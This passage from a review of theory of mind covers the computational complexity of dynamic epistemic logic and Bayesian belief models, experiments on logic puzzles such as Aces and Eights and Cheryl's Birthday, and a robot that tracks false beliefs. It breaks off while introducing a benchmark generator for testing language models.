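3. A computer can simulate human thinking with at most a polynomial slowdown.
4. People have only those capacities that are tractable.

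If all four are true, no human capacity consists of answering every DBU question correctly.

DBU is provably PSPACE-complete for both knowledge and belief, even with only two agents. Finding out what Sally believes is at least as hard as checking one proposed answer, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the yes-or-no format. The second premise is unproven, but it follows if P and NP are different, as is widely believed.

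The third premise depends on the invariance thesis, which says that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, and on the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a mechanical procedure can. Van de Pol accepts both and cites a few dissenters on the Church-Turing thesis, including John Lucas and Roger Penrose. The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that the mind does something no computer can. The brain's parallel processing does not undermine the argument, because a brain has a fixed number of neurons. Working in parallel therefore multiplies its speed only by a constant, while each additional coin toss can double the work.

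The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Complexity classes describe how running time grows as inputs get larger without limit, but people only face situations of limited size. An exponential algorithm might be fast enough for every situation that people have met. Van de Pol and colleagues answer that real life is much larger and more varied than any laboratory task, so a theory has to scale up. Estimates of running time support this answer if hard cases occur at all. At 10^18 steps per second, van de Pol's generous limit for a brain, a method that needs 2^n steps for n coin tosses would take about a second for 60 tosses and 39 years for 90.

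Van de Pol asks whether DBU might be too expressive and describe more than people can do, and the argument shows that it does. Anyone who offers DBU as a theory of human thinking therefore needs to say which inputs it is meant for. Restricting it to small values of e and u makes the problem easy and still covers the standard false-belief tasks. But that restriction may be too tight, because it doesn't obviously cover a novel with hundreds of events, which many readers can follow.

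### Is nesting to blame?

Van de Pol and colleagues found no evidence that the intractability of DBU comes from higher-order thinking, since DBU is NP-hard even for first-order questions. They suggested looking instead at the number of steps of change and the number of things that might happen at each step. Neither is specific to social situations, so in their view the intractability doesn't come from a specialised form of reasoning about minds.

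Intractability is a property of a problem and concerns how fast the work grows whatever algorithm one uses, while difficulty concerns how people cope with a particular task. An extra level of nesting in the question adds only one more row of labels for a computer to fill in, but it could still overload a person's working memory. *Tractability and the computational mind*, an overview of research on this subject, includes a case of social reasoning in which the apparent levels of difficulty for people don't match the levels of computational complexity. So the theorem neither rules out nor explains people making more mistakes at higher orders.

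The proof with the coins and the flag supports the idea that the source of the difficulty isn't social, since Blair is its only agent. Somebody planning a timetable has to satisfy the same kind of constraints without thinking about anyone's mind. But de Haan and van de Pol's classification supports the opposite view for events that convey information without changing any facts. With one designated world and one designated event in each update, checking is in P for one agent and PSPACE-complete for two, so adding a second mind to reason about makes the problem intractable. The claim that the source isn't social is therefore convincing only when events change facts.

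The conclusion about order depends on how one measures order. Van de Pol and colleagues measured the modal depth of the question, but Bolander and Lequen point out that answering it may require deeper reasoning. In the muddy children puzzle, "Does the first child know that she is muddy?" is a first-order question, but after two silences the answer depends on what she knows about what the second child knows about what the third child knows. With ten muddy children, the question after nine silences is still first-order, but the reasoning is ten levels deep. In general, the required depth can reach o + uc, so it can grow with the updates and preconditions as well as with the question.

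Limiting the depth of reasoning isn't enough on its own either. In the proof with the coins and the flag, the preconditions mention only facts and the question is first-order, so the reasoning never goes beyond depth one. The problem is still NP-hard because the number of coins can grow. Bolander and Lequen agree that other limits are necessary, and their tractability result for DBU(d) also bounds the numbers of agents and facts. They consider these bounds reasonable because people usually reason about a fixed environment. In every version of DBU that is hard despite few agents and facts, the required depth can grow without limit, which supports their suggestion that depth is the real source of complexity.

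The two papers therefore disagree very little about the mathematics. DBU becomes easy only when several features are small together, so which feature seems to make it hard depends on which others are already assumed to be small. Van de Pol and colleagues think people may consider only a few steps and a few possible events at a time, while Bolander and Lequen think people deal with few agents and facts. Both are guesses about everyday life, and van de Pol and colleagues say theirs needs empirical testing.

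Considering a few steps at a time does not by itself keep the model small, however. Someone who processes thirty coin tosses one by one still ends up with 2^30 worlds, because each update starts from the model that the previous one produced. She can keep the model small only by dropping or merging possibilities between updates, as Bolander and Lequen's contraction does.

Their own assumption has a different weakness, which is that a fixed environment need not be a small one. Even two agents and one fact leave a lot of room. Suppose Ayla and Blair may or may not have seen a coin, and may or may not know what the other has seen. The table counts the situations that questions up to a given depth can tell apart, using the S5 conditions for knowledge:

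| Depth | Possible states of knowledge for each agent | Distinguishable situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| 2 | 2^3 = 8 | 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 |
| 3 | 2^15 = 32,768 | 2 × 32,768 × 32,768 = 2,147,483,648 |

At depth one, each agent either knows how the coin landed or doesn't. At depth two, Ayla's state is the set of combinations she considers possible. Each combination is a coin result plus whether Blair knows it. There are four combinations, and the set must include the actual one, so Ayla has 2^3 = 8 possible states. At depth three, Blair has eight possible states instead of two, so there are sixteen combinations and Ayla has 2^15 possible states. At depth four, the number of situations has almost 40,000 digits.

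A single story produces only a few of these situations, so the table doesn't show that third-order questions are too hard to answer. But beyond depth two, the proof of tractability alone does little to support a theory of human thinking. Such a theory would also need evidence that everyday stories stay far below the bound.

### Rare cases and shortcuts

A worst-case hardness result can hold even if nearly every real situation is easy. Van de Pol and colleagues treat DBU as one part of theory of mind and infer that the whole capacity must be at least as hard. This follows only if the whole capacity also has to handle the hard inputs, which people may never meet.

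Some philosophers, including Marc Slors, believe that people reason about mental states much less often than it seems, and mostly rely on familiar social narratives and direct perception of what others are trying to do. This could make hard cases even rarer. It could also make them more common among the cases people reason about explicitly, since people would handle routine situations by habit and reason only about the unusual ones. Either way, the rarity of hard cases is only part of an explanation, because the FPT-cognition thesis requires a theorist to name the feature that makes the common cases easy and then check that they have it.

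Another common response is that people use a heuristic, a quick method that is often right, instead of computing the exact answer. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that this can't rescue a theory. Suppose a psychologist holds that people compute DBU and do so with a fast heuristic. On some inputs, the heuristic's answer must differ from the correct one. Her account of what people compute and her account of how they compute it then predict different answers for those inputs. The heuristic also can't explain how people reach the correct answers on those inputs, because it doesn't produce them.

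Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, unless P = NP. This is their reply to the possible defence that the mistakes are too few to matter. If the heuristic were wrong on only finitely many inputs, a programmer could store the right answers to those inputs in a table, and checking the table first would give a fast algorithm that is always right. The argument is correct, but infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny proportion of all inputs. If a problem's only hard inputs are those that begin with twenty zeros, a program that gets all the others right fails on fewer than one in a million. The argument therefore doesn't exclude a heuristic that is almost always right in practice.

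Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the account of what people compute until the quick method computes it exactly. DBU(d) is such a revision, because any answer its algorithm gives counts as correct for DBU(d). The revised theory makes a single prediction for each input. Some of these are predictions of error, such as the wrong answer DBU(0) gives in the chocolate task, and experimenters can check whether people make the same mistake.

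Ian Apperly, whose worries about intractability helped to start this debate, tries to resolve them by proposing that adults have two kinds of process for theory of mind, one efficient but inflexible and the other flexible but demanding. Van de Pol objects that this is a theory about how people compute, and that no choice of method can make an intractable function tractable. She is right if the two processes together are supposed to handle every input. But Apperly's proposal can also be read as a restriction on the inputs, with the efficient process covering only certain simple situations. A psychologist would then have to say which situations these are, and the flexible process would still need limits of its own.

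Van de Pol shows that replacing the product update with a rule that keeps the models small would change the answers in some cases. If the answers all stayed the same, DBU would be tractable, contradicting the complexity result. She leaves open whether some other model could capture the essentials of theory of mind with less computation.

### What DBU takes for granted

Every DBU problem starts with a list of the relevant facts, agents and events. In real life, somebody has to draw up that list, and Apperly's argument for intractability is about this stage. He says people work out what someone thinks by looking for the most plausible explanation of the evidence, and that any piece of information might matter. Van de Pol objects that a large search space alone doesn't make a problem hard, but she agrees that the input to DBU already contains a large part of the solution.

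She adds that the hardness results would carry over to a theory that included the choice of what to consider. Whether they would depends on how people choose. If Ayla tosses 30 coins and someone is asked what Blair thinks about the seventh, they need only two worlds if they ignore the other 29, instead of about a billion. Good selection may be what keeps everyday inputs easy. But selection may itself be intractable, and no result about DBU can settle whether it is.

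Logical omniscience is a more serious problem than it may appear. Van de Pol says that it doesn't affect her complexity results, and mathematically it doesn't. She suggests that weaker conditions on the relations might give a more realistic notion of belief. These would help with introspection but not with omniscience, which doesn't depend on those conditions.

The assumption that agents are perfect reasoners also affects what the hardness proofs show about people. Suppose no pattern of the thirty coins meets a certain long list of constraints. In DBU, Blair then believes that the constraints can't all hold, and an observer has to work this out to answer correctly. But a real Blair probably hasn't worked it out and has no such belief. Some of the computation in DBU therefore goes into predicting the conclusions of a perfect reasoner. An observer who knows that Blair is an ordinary person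 could correctly answer that she has no idea whether the constraints can all hold. A theory of imperfect agents might not be easier overall, though, because it would also have to specify which conclusions Blair does reach.

DBU has no operators for wanting, fearing or hoping, and it doesn't predict how people will act on their beliefs. Adding these wouldn't remove the hardness, because the extended problem would still contain every DBU question. A story with few events and few updates is easy for DBU, but the same story might be intractable if the problem also included working out what everyone wants and will do next.

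### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian models of theory of mind are also computational-level accounts, and they include desires and degrees of belief. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested one with an animation of a student looking for lunch. The campus has two parking spots for food trucks, and any of three trucks may be there: Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The student can see the Korean truck in the first spot but can't see the second spot, which is round a corner. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. Most viewers inferred that he likes Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese.

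Van de Pol modelled the same scene in DBU, with one world for each order of preference:

| What the student does | Orders still possible, favourite first |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | all six |
| Walks past the Korean truck | Mexican-Korean-Lebanese, Mexican-Lebanese-Korean, Lebanese-Mexican-Korean, Lebanese-Korean-Mexican |
| Sees the Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one | Mexican-Korean-Lebanese |

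The result is right, but the modeller did most of the reasoning. The preconditions of the two events specify which preference orders remain possible, so she had to infer those orders from the student's behaviour before writing the model, much as Bolander had to know that Sally would miss the move. Van de Pol herself says that representing preferences as basic facts may look ad hoc.

In the Bayesian model, the inference comes from an assumption about how the student plans. The observer assumes that he tends to choose efficient ways of getting what he wants, given what he believes. She then reasons backwards from his route with Bayes' rule:

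P(beliefs and desires | route) ∝ P(route | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer gave to those beliefs and desires before she saw him move. Suppose each of the three trucks is equally likely to be his favourite. He walks past the Korean truck 10% of the time if it is his favourite, perhaps out of curiosity, and 90% of the time if it isn't. Once he has walked past, the probability that Korean is his favourite falls from 33% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 5%. In van de Pol's model it falls to zero, and no later event can raise it.

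Degrees of belief matter in everyday life too. In van de Pol's example, someone is fairly sure that the supermarket is open until ten and less sure that it sells a particular brand of chocolate. In an ordinary epistemic model, both are just possible. A plausibility model can rank the worlds, but it doesn't represent how much more likely one is than another.

However, the Bayesian model needs a prior, and the animation doesn't supply one. Participants also rated what the student had believed about the hidden parking spot. Van de Pol left these ratings out because she saw no basis for them without assumptions about the student's earlier experience.

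The other weakness of Bayesian models is in how they handle nesting. Van de Pol wrote in 2015 that they had not yet treated order (the number of nested levels) as something that can vary, and that it wasn't clear how they could do so without a built-in limit. The simulated buyers and sellers in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* reason about each other's reasoning, but only to a chosen level, whereas a formula in DBU can have any depth.

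Intractability also affects Bayesian models. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, discusses a computation that many of them share. Given a set of observations, a set of hypotheses, and a network that records how they depend on one another, the task is to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, for example the beliefs and desires that best explain the route someone took. This is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, for every fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

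Many modellers nevertheless report that their approximate algorithms are fast and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such algorithms perform well only on inputs for which the problem is tractable, and the theory covers far more inputs than these. A Bayesian theory therefore needs explicit restrictions, as DBU does. PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be harder than the hardest problems in NP, but this isn't a reason to prefer the Bayesian account, because its problem has different inputs from DBU and no nested beliefs.

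One restriction that does work is a limit on the network's treewidth, which measures how far its connections are from forming a branching tree. A chain in which each step depends only on the one before has a low treewidth, however long it gets. If everyone's choices in a group depend directly on everyone else's, the treewidth grows with the group. A Bayesian observer may therefore find it easy to interpret the behaviour of one student looking for lunch, and much harder to interpret that of twenty friends who are all trying to guess where the others will eat.

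## Testing the models against people's reasoning

An epistemic model gives the conclusions of a perfect reasoner, so on its own it predicts people's answers poorly. Researchers therefore choose a puzzle with few possible worlds, so that nobody can dispute the model, and then weaken the reasoner. They may limit how deeply she can nest one person's knowledge inside another's, or give her a chance of failing to rule out a world that she should. Each weakened version predicts an answer to every puzzle, and the researchers check which version's predictions are closest to participants' answers. These studies use logic puzzles because adults find standard false-belief tasks too easy for their answers to distinguish the versions.

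### Aces and Eights

Aces and Eights is a game for three players with four aces and four eights. Each player gets two cards, which the other players can see but she can't, and the last two cards stay face down. The players take turns saying whether they know their own cards. Suits don't matter, so there are 19 possible deals, each a world in the epistemic model. Each statement is a public announcement that deletes some of these worlds, as in the muddy children puzzle.

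In *Does Amy Know Ben Knows You Know Your Cards?*, Cedegao, Ham and Holliday (2021) had people play against two computer players, Amy and Ben, who never make mistakes. In one deal, the participant has two aces (AA), Amy has an ace and an eight (A8), and Ben has two eights (88). Ben speaks first, then the participant, then Amy. The participant sees one ace and three eights among the other players' cards, so her own hand must be AA or A8.

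| Speaker | Statement | A deal this rules out (participant, Amy, Ben) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | "I don't know" | AA, AA, 88 | Ben would have seen all four aces |
| Participant | "I don't know" | AA, 88, 88 | She would have seen all four eights |
| Amy | "I know" | A8, A8, 88 | Amy couldn't have told whether she had AA or A8 |

Amy sees two aces and two eights, so at first she could have any hand. The first two statements rule out AA and 88, so she knows she has A8. If the participant had A8 instead, Amy would have seen one ace and three eights, and the earlier statements wouldn't have helped her. So when Amy says she knows her hand, the participant can conclude that her own hand is two aces. This is second-order reasoning, because the participant has to consider what Amy knows about what Ben and the participant knew.

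Cedegao and colleagues recruited 306 people online and analysed the answers of 211. They excluded most of the others for failing attention checks, giving impossible answers or taking too long. Each participant played ten games, and winning a game required a correct answer on every turn. Participants earned $5 plus 50 cents for each win. A perfect reasoner would win all ten games, but participants won 4.16 on average.

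### Limiting how far a player looks

Cedegao and colleagues' main model gives each player a level from 0 to 4. At level 0, she considers only the deals that fit the cards she can see. At level 1, she also considers any deal that some player would think possible if one of those were the actual deal. Each higher level repeats this step once more. She can't work out what anyone knows in the deals first considered at her own level, so no announcement lets her rule them out.

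In the example, a level-1 player starts with two deals and adds six at the edge. One of the six is (AA, AA, 88), and because it is at the edge, Ben's statement doesn't rule it out for her. As far as the player can tell, Amy can't know her own cards in either of the two starting deals. When Amy says she does know, the player has no deals left and has to guess. At level 2, the six deals are no longer at the edge, and the player solves the game.

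Under this limit, the player ignores worlds that are too far away, whereas DBU(d) merges worlds that agree up to a certain depth.

The model has two more parameters. One is the probability that the player actually deletes a deal that an announcement rules out. The other, called noise, is the probability that she claims to know her cards when she is still unsure. Cedegao and colleagues compared this model, SUWEB, with three others:

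| Model | Limit on level | Sources of error besides the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy DEL | no | Guessing on any turn |
| SUWNB | no | Failing to delete individual deals, and guessing |
| SIWEB | yes | Missing a whole announcement, and guessing |
| SUWEB | yes | Failing to delete individual deals, and guessing |

They fitted each model by finding the parameter values that made a participant's answers most probable. That probability is the likelihood, L. Extra parameters tend to raise the likelihood even if they correspond to nothing real, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. Two common measures do this, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations:

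AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. With more than seven observations, BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC does. SUWEB clearly had the best AIC, but its BIC was not significantly better than that of SUWNB, which has no limit on level and therefore one fewer parameter. On these scores, the case for a depth limit depends on how heavily one penalises the extra parameter.

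Differences in accuracy between games give better evidence for the limit. After an adjustment for guessing, participants were much more accurate in games that require level 0 or 1 than in games that require a higher level. SUWEB reproduced this drop reasonably well, but SUWNB didn't. However, SIWEB came closer to the data than SUWEB in the level-1 games, so it remains uncertain whether people miss whole announcements or only some of their consequences.

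Participants' fitted levels roughly followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.87, except that many more participants were at level 1 than such a distribution predicts. Economists have found a similar distribution, with a mean of about 1.5, in games where players try to outguess one another.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the games that require levels 2, 3 and 4, which doesn't fit a simple depth limit. If each level made the reasoning harder, accuracy should have been lowest in the level-4 games. A later analysis of the same games suggests that participants could often win the supposedly difficult ones without deep reasoning.

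### The same answers, a different level

Top, Jonker and colleagues (2024) object in *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* that SUWEB doesn't really limit nesting. A player who has only a few deals in mind can still move among them, from Amy's view to Ben's and back, as often as she likes. By level 4 she has all 19 deals in mind and reasons perfectly.

In this logic, an agent of order n treats everyone else as an agent of order n − 1. The order drops only when an agent takes another person's perspective, not when they reason about their own knowledge. For each deal, the model records which players still consider it possible, and at which orders. When Ben says that he doesn't know his cards, the model removes the deal (AA, AA, 88) for Ben at every order and for the other players at order one or above. At order zero, the others still consider it possible because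 they can't reason about what Ben knows.

In the example, a first-order participant treats Amy as someone who learned nothing from the earlier statements. Amy's claim to know her cards then contradicts every deal the participant considered possible. Under SUWEB the participant would guess at this point, but in Top and colleagues' model the participant answers "I don't know". A second-order participant gets the right answer.

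Top and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of the same 211 participants. They used random-effects Bayesian model selection, which estimates how common each strategy is in the population that the participants come from. A strategy gets more weight if it correctly predicts more of a participant's answers. They also used this method to refit Cedegao and colleagues' levels without the random deletion and noise:

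| Model | Most common level or order | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| SUWEB, original fit | 1 | over 45% |
| SUWEB levels without randomness, refitted | 2 | over 40% |
| Top and colleagues' model | 2 | over 35% |

The first two rows use the same participants and the same definition of a level, yet the most common level changes from one to two. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a model treats wrong answers as random slips or as the result of limited reasoning depth. Top and colleagues describe second-order reasoners as the majority, but in their model these reasoners are the largest group without being a majority.

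On average, the best-fitting order predicted 72% of a participant's answers. Random guessing would match about 25%, since there are four possible answers: "I don't know" and three possible hands. That baseline is too low, because a model that always answered "I don't know", the most common answer, would beat it. The model would probably score below 72% on new games, because Top and colleagues chose each participant's order using the same answers they then tested it on.

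The model places about 14% of people at order five, but they don't necessarily use fifth-order reasoning. Top and colleagues point out that a player can win many of the games that supposedly require level 3 or 4 by saying "I don't know" on every turn. This would also explain why accuracy didn't fall after level 2.

A player can also give the right answer because she is confused. In two of the games, a level-2 player in the refitted SUWEB model rules out every deal she was considering and correctly answers "I don't know". A second-order player in Top and colleagues' model wrongly claims to know her cards, because she treats the computer players as first-order reasoners. This assumption is questionable, since the participants knew that Amy and Ben always answered correctly.

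### Depth as a budget

In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) limit depth differently and don't fit their logic to human data. They give each agent a depth, a whole number that can differ from world to world. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world she considers possible and her depth is at least the modal depth of φ. An agent of depth 1 can know that Blair knows heads, but not that Blair knows that Ayla knows heads. Unlike Top and colleagues, they count every knowledge operator, so the repetition in "Ayla knows that Ayla knows" adds to the modal depth too.

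Following an announcement of modal depth m also uses up m of an agent's depth, leaving less for later reasoning. An agent without enough depth misses the announcement. To represent this, the update keeps a copy of the old model, in which nobody made the announcement, alongside the updated one. The agent who missed the announcement can't tell the two apart.

Arthaud and Rinard also consider a simpler rule that reduces everyone's depth after every announcement, but it leads to what they call amnesia. An agent who hears an announcement too deep for her ends up with a negative depth and no longer knows anything, not even that a tautology is true.

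For the muddy children puzzle, they prove that if k children are muddy, a child can work out that she is muddy only if her depth is at least k − 1 and she knows that it is. Another child's statement that he doesn't know whether he is muddy has modal depth one, so following it uses up one unit of her depth. With three muddy children, she needs a depth of at least 2 to follow the statements of the other two. A child of depth 1 follows the first statement but not the second, so she never finds out that she is muddy.

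Her own depth may not be enough. If she thinks that the second child may have missed the third child's statement, she learns nothing useful from the second child's failure to work out the answer. Arthaud and Rinard prove that she will succeed if she also knows that the second child knows she has depth at least 1. The condition extends in the same way to more children. A group may therefore fail the puzzle because its members doubt one another's abilities, even if all of them could follow the argument. In Aces and Eights, participants are told that the computer players are perfect, which avoids this problem.

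Limiting the agents in this way makes model checking harder, because whoever checks the formula has to keep track of who followed which announcement. Model checking takes polynomial time with ordinary public announcements, but it is NP-hard in Arthaud and Rinard's logic, where each announcement can almost double the number of worlds. DBU(d) limits the person doing the checking instead, so it can make the problem easier.

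### Puzzles that are hard to guess

Minculescu, Top and colleagues argue in *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles* (2025) that the existing data are too weak to test logics like these. Aces and Eights has only four possible answers, and another well-known puzzle, the Wise Men, has two, so guessing often works. They also criticise a 2002 study by Hayashi for giving everyone the puzzles in the same order, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of difficulty from those of practice or tiredness.

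One experiment used a puzzle called Cheryl's Birthday. Cheryl lists ten possible dates for her birthday, then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Participants have to work out the date from what the two men say about their knowledge. They choose from the ten dates, "No solution" and "Multiple solutions", so a random guess has about an 8% chance of being correct.

The second-order puzzle has the dates 17 and 18 May, 14 June, 16 and 18 July, 15, 16 and 17 August, and 14 and 15 September. Albert says that he doesn't know the birthday, which rules out June, because it has only one date. Bernard then says that he didn't know at first but now does. Every day on the list occurs in two months, so ruling out June must have eliminated one of Bernard's two possible dates. The day is therefore the 14th, and the birthday is 14 September.

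Forty-nine students had 45 minutes to solve eight puzzles, two of each order, in random order and with pen and paper. The results are for the 42 who finished:

| Order | What participants learn from the conversation | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bernard knows the birthday | 82.1% | 131 seconds |
| 2 | Albert doesn't know it; Bernard then works it out | 51.2% | 194 seconds |
| 3 | Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know it; Bernard then works it out | 34.5% | 258 seconds |
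| 4 | Bernard knows that Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know it; Albert then works it out | 2.4% | 262 seconds |

Only two of the 84 answers to fourth-order puzzles were correct, which is worse than guessing. Some versions replaced the months and days with hairstyles and colours, types of coffee, or toys and their locations, but this did not significantly affect accuracy or time taken.

The drop is much clearer than in Aces and Eights, but order may not be its only cause. Minculescu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-order puzzles have more complicated conversations and need more steps, so they also demand more working memory. The researchers created different versions of each puzzle by renaming or reversing the options, which kept the logical structure the same, so the experiment compares only four logical problems, one for each order. The fourth-order problem may be unusually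 hard for some reason other than its order.

### Dropping part of a sentence

Wrong answers can be more informative than the overall success rate, because different limits on reasoning lead to different mistakes. In *Cutting Cheryl's Birthday Cake*, her thesis on the same experiment, Minculescu (2024) proposed that people who can't process a deeply nested statement remove parts of it until they can. They then treat the shortened statement as the original.

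The dates in the fourth-order puzzle are 15 and 18 May, 14 and 15 June, 17 and 18 July, and 16 and 17 of both August and September. Bernard says he knows that Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know the birthday. The 14th occurs only in June, so if the month were June, Albert couldn't be sure that Bernard doesn't know. Bernard must therefore know that the month isn't June, which rules out the 14th and the 15th because both occur in June. May then has one date left, so Albert can work out that the birthday is 18 May.

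Someone who shortens Bernard's statement to "I don't know" rules out only 14 June. June then has one date left, and the answer seems to be 15 June. Other ways of shortening the statement give other results:

| What the participant takes Bernard to say | Predicted answer | Share of actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know that you know that I don't know" | 18 May (correct) | 2% |
| "You know that I don't know" | No solution | 7% |
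| "I don't know" | 15 June | 26% |
| "I know" | 14 June | 13% |

The most common answer was 15 June, which the model predicts if people cut the statement from the front until only one knowledge operator remains. This is good evidence that many participants used part of the information rather than guessing. A model in which they ignored everything too deep for them would not explain why so many chose this date.

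The model does worse on the third-order puzzle. People who keep only one operator should answer "No solution", but only 7% of answers were "No solution", while 37% were correct. Those who solved this puzzle must have understood a statement with two operators. If they cut Bernard's statement down to two operators in the fourth-order puzzle, they should have answered "No solution", but few participants did. Minculescu suggests that people may have avoided this answer because they were told in the instructions that the birthday is on the list. They may also have shortened the statement again when the first attempt gave no date, which the model doesn't allow.

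Minculescu estimated, using the same statistical method as Top and colleagues, that about 71% of people use some form of cutting. The best-fitting version, which keeps two operators, accounted for about 33%. It did better than a model of perfect reasoning, but the two models give different answers only to the fourth-order puzzle, where the cutting model matched seven of the 97 answers and the perfect reasoner matched two. Its advantage therefore comes from five answers out of 381. The many participants who chose 15 June are stronger evidence for cutting than this comparison. When Minculescu fitted the models to wrong answers only, the random model had the largest share, about 43%.

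### What the puzzles can measure

These experiments show that models of perfect reasoning describe people poorly in such puzzles, and that people's mistakes are not all random. They don't establish a single depth limit for human theory of mind, because a limit measured in one task may depend on the task as much as on the person. The most common level in Aces and Eights changed with the method of analysis, and in Cheryl's Birthday a third of answers were correct at order three. In some story tasks, most people answered even higher-order questions correctly.

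A low score may also reflect a lack of effort. In the drawing story described earlier, participants answered fifth-order questions more accurately when they received a large bonus, more encouragement and easier questions first. Work by Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), which doesn't use dynamic epistemic logic, suggests that people may be capable of deeper reasoning but rarely find it worthwhile. They worked out which strategies predict other people's behaviour well with little computation, and found that even sophisticated simulated agents avoided representing beliefs unless they had to. Agents using a simpler strategy tended to make mistakes in the same situations as young children and non-human primates.

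The puzzles also leave out a large part of everyday reasoning, because nobody in them lies or makes a mistake. In real life, people trust some speakers more than others. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) points out that dynamic epistemic logic needs an extension, such as plausibility models, to represent these differences in trust. None of the three human studies tests such an extension.

The complexity claims are even harder to test with these results. According to van de Pol and colleagues, order might not be what makes theory of mind intractable. The falling scores in Cheryl's Birthday don't contradict this, because the claim is about how the work grows as inputs get larger, and the puzzles stay the same size. Aces and Eights always starts with 19 worlds and Cheryl's Birthday with ten. All the events are public announcements, so the number of worlds never grows as it does in the hard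 cases of DBU.

The solving times don't establish a growth rate either. The average rose by about 64 seconds at each step from order one to order three, which looks linear. It hardly rose at order four, but almost nobody solved those puzzles, so the time mostly measures how long people tried before choosing a wrong answer. With only four points, each from a different logical problem, many curves would fit.

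A more direct test would keep the order fixed and increase one other feature at a time. Participants could answer first-order questions about Blair after she has missed two, four or eight coin tosses, with constraints that prevent them from considering each coin separately. A second series could keep the number of tosses fixed and increase the order. If accuracy fell faster in the first series, the result would support van de Pol and colleagues' suggestion that people depend on having few steps and few possible events to consider. It wouldn't prove anything about a complexity class, because any finite set of solving times is compatible with both polynomial and exponential growth. Researchers would also need to find out how many steps and possible events people face in everyday situations, which they can't learn from laboratory puzzles.

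## Theory-of-mind models in robots and tests of language models

In the examples so far, a person read the story and wrote the event models. A robot has to produce them from camera images. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has only the text. Either can make mistakes before any reasoning about beliefs begins.

### From camera images to beliefs

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) put a version of Bolander's Sally-Anne model on the humanoid robot Pepper. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes. They can move the cubes and enter or leave the room. At any point, someone can ask the robot where one person believes a cube is, or where that person believes the other person believes it is.

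The robot gets from images to beliefs in four steps:

1. **Detection.** Two cameras film the table and the people. Neural networks recognise faces and body poses, and printed markers identify the cubes and boxes.
2. **Events.** If-then rules turn positions into events. If a hand enters a small sphere around a cube, the person has picked it up. If the cube then disappears at the opening of a box, she has put it in that box.
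3. **Actions.** The robot translates each event into a change of facts, such as "the red cube is in box 2". When somebody enters or leaves, it records that the people in the room see one another and that nobody outside sees them.
4. **Update.** The robot makes two copies of every world, one in which the action happens and one in which nothing does. From the actual world, the arrows of people who saw the action stay in the first copy, and everyone else's lead to the second.

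The fourth step doubles the model every time, but the robot then drops every world that isn't connected to the actual one by a chain of arrows. This keeps the model small in these tasks, and the updates run in real time.

Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 trials, and the robot identified the false belief in every trial. The perfect score applies to its reasoning, not to the whole system, because in most trials the robot missed at least one action and the participant had to repeat it. Usually the cube had moved too fast for the camera to read its marker.

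Dissing and Bolander also acted out one second-order task that they had designed on paper and had not programmed the robot to solve. It involves three people, here called Ayla, Blair and Carol, and a red cube that starts in box 1. Ayla leaves, Blair moves the cube to box 2 and leaves, and Carol moves it back. Ayla then returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. Ayla and Blair now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly. It represents the story as ten actions. If it kept every copy, these would turn one world into 1,024, but only four worlds remain at the end.

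People can ask the robot about beliefs nested to any depth. Dissing and Bolander claim that it will pass every false-belief task made up of these kinds of action, if it perceives the actions correctly. But the range of actions is narrow, and everybody has to know who is in the room, because the update rule checks who is watching in the actual world only. The robot would therefore fail the chocolate task, in which John secretly watches Mary. Buckingham and colleagues later corrected the same mistake in the language mA∗.

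The designers also supplied the markers, the if-then rules, the list of relations the robot can represent, and the assumption that people in the room see everything that happens there. The model treats the robot as never wrong, so it cannot represent the robot discovering its own mistake. Dissing and Bolander suggest plausibility models as a remedy.

They gave the robot one practical use for its model. If someone says she has come for a particular cube, the robot checks whether she is wrong about where it is, and speaks only if she is. Later, in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) turned to planning, with a robot that coordinates with people by taking their perspective.

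### Answer keys from a model checker

Researchers who test language models need questions that have reliable answers and, preferably, don't appear in the models' training data. A program can generate new problems and use a model checker to find the answers. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) does this with SMCDEL, the symbolic checker described earlier. Its generator chooses a few people, a fact about each of them, who can see which facts, some public announcements, and a statement of at most second order. It writes the problem in both English and SMCDEL's input language, and SMCDEL determines whether the statement follows.

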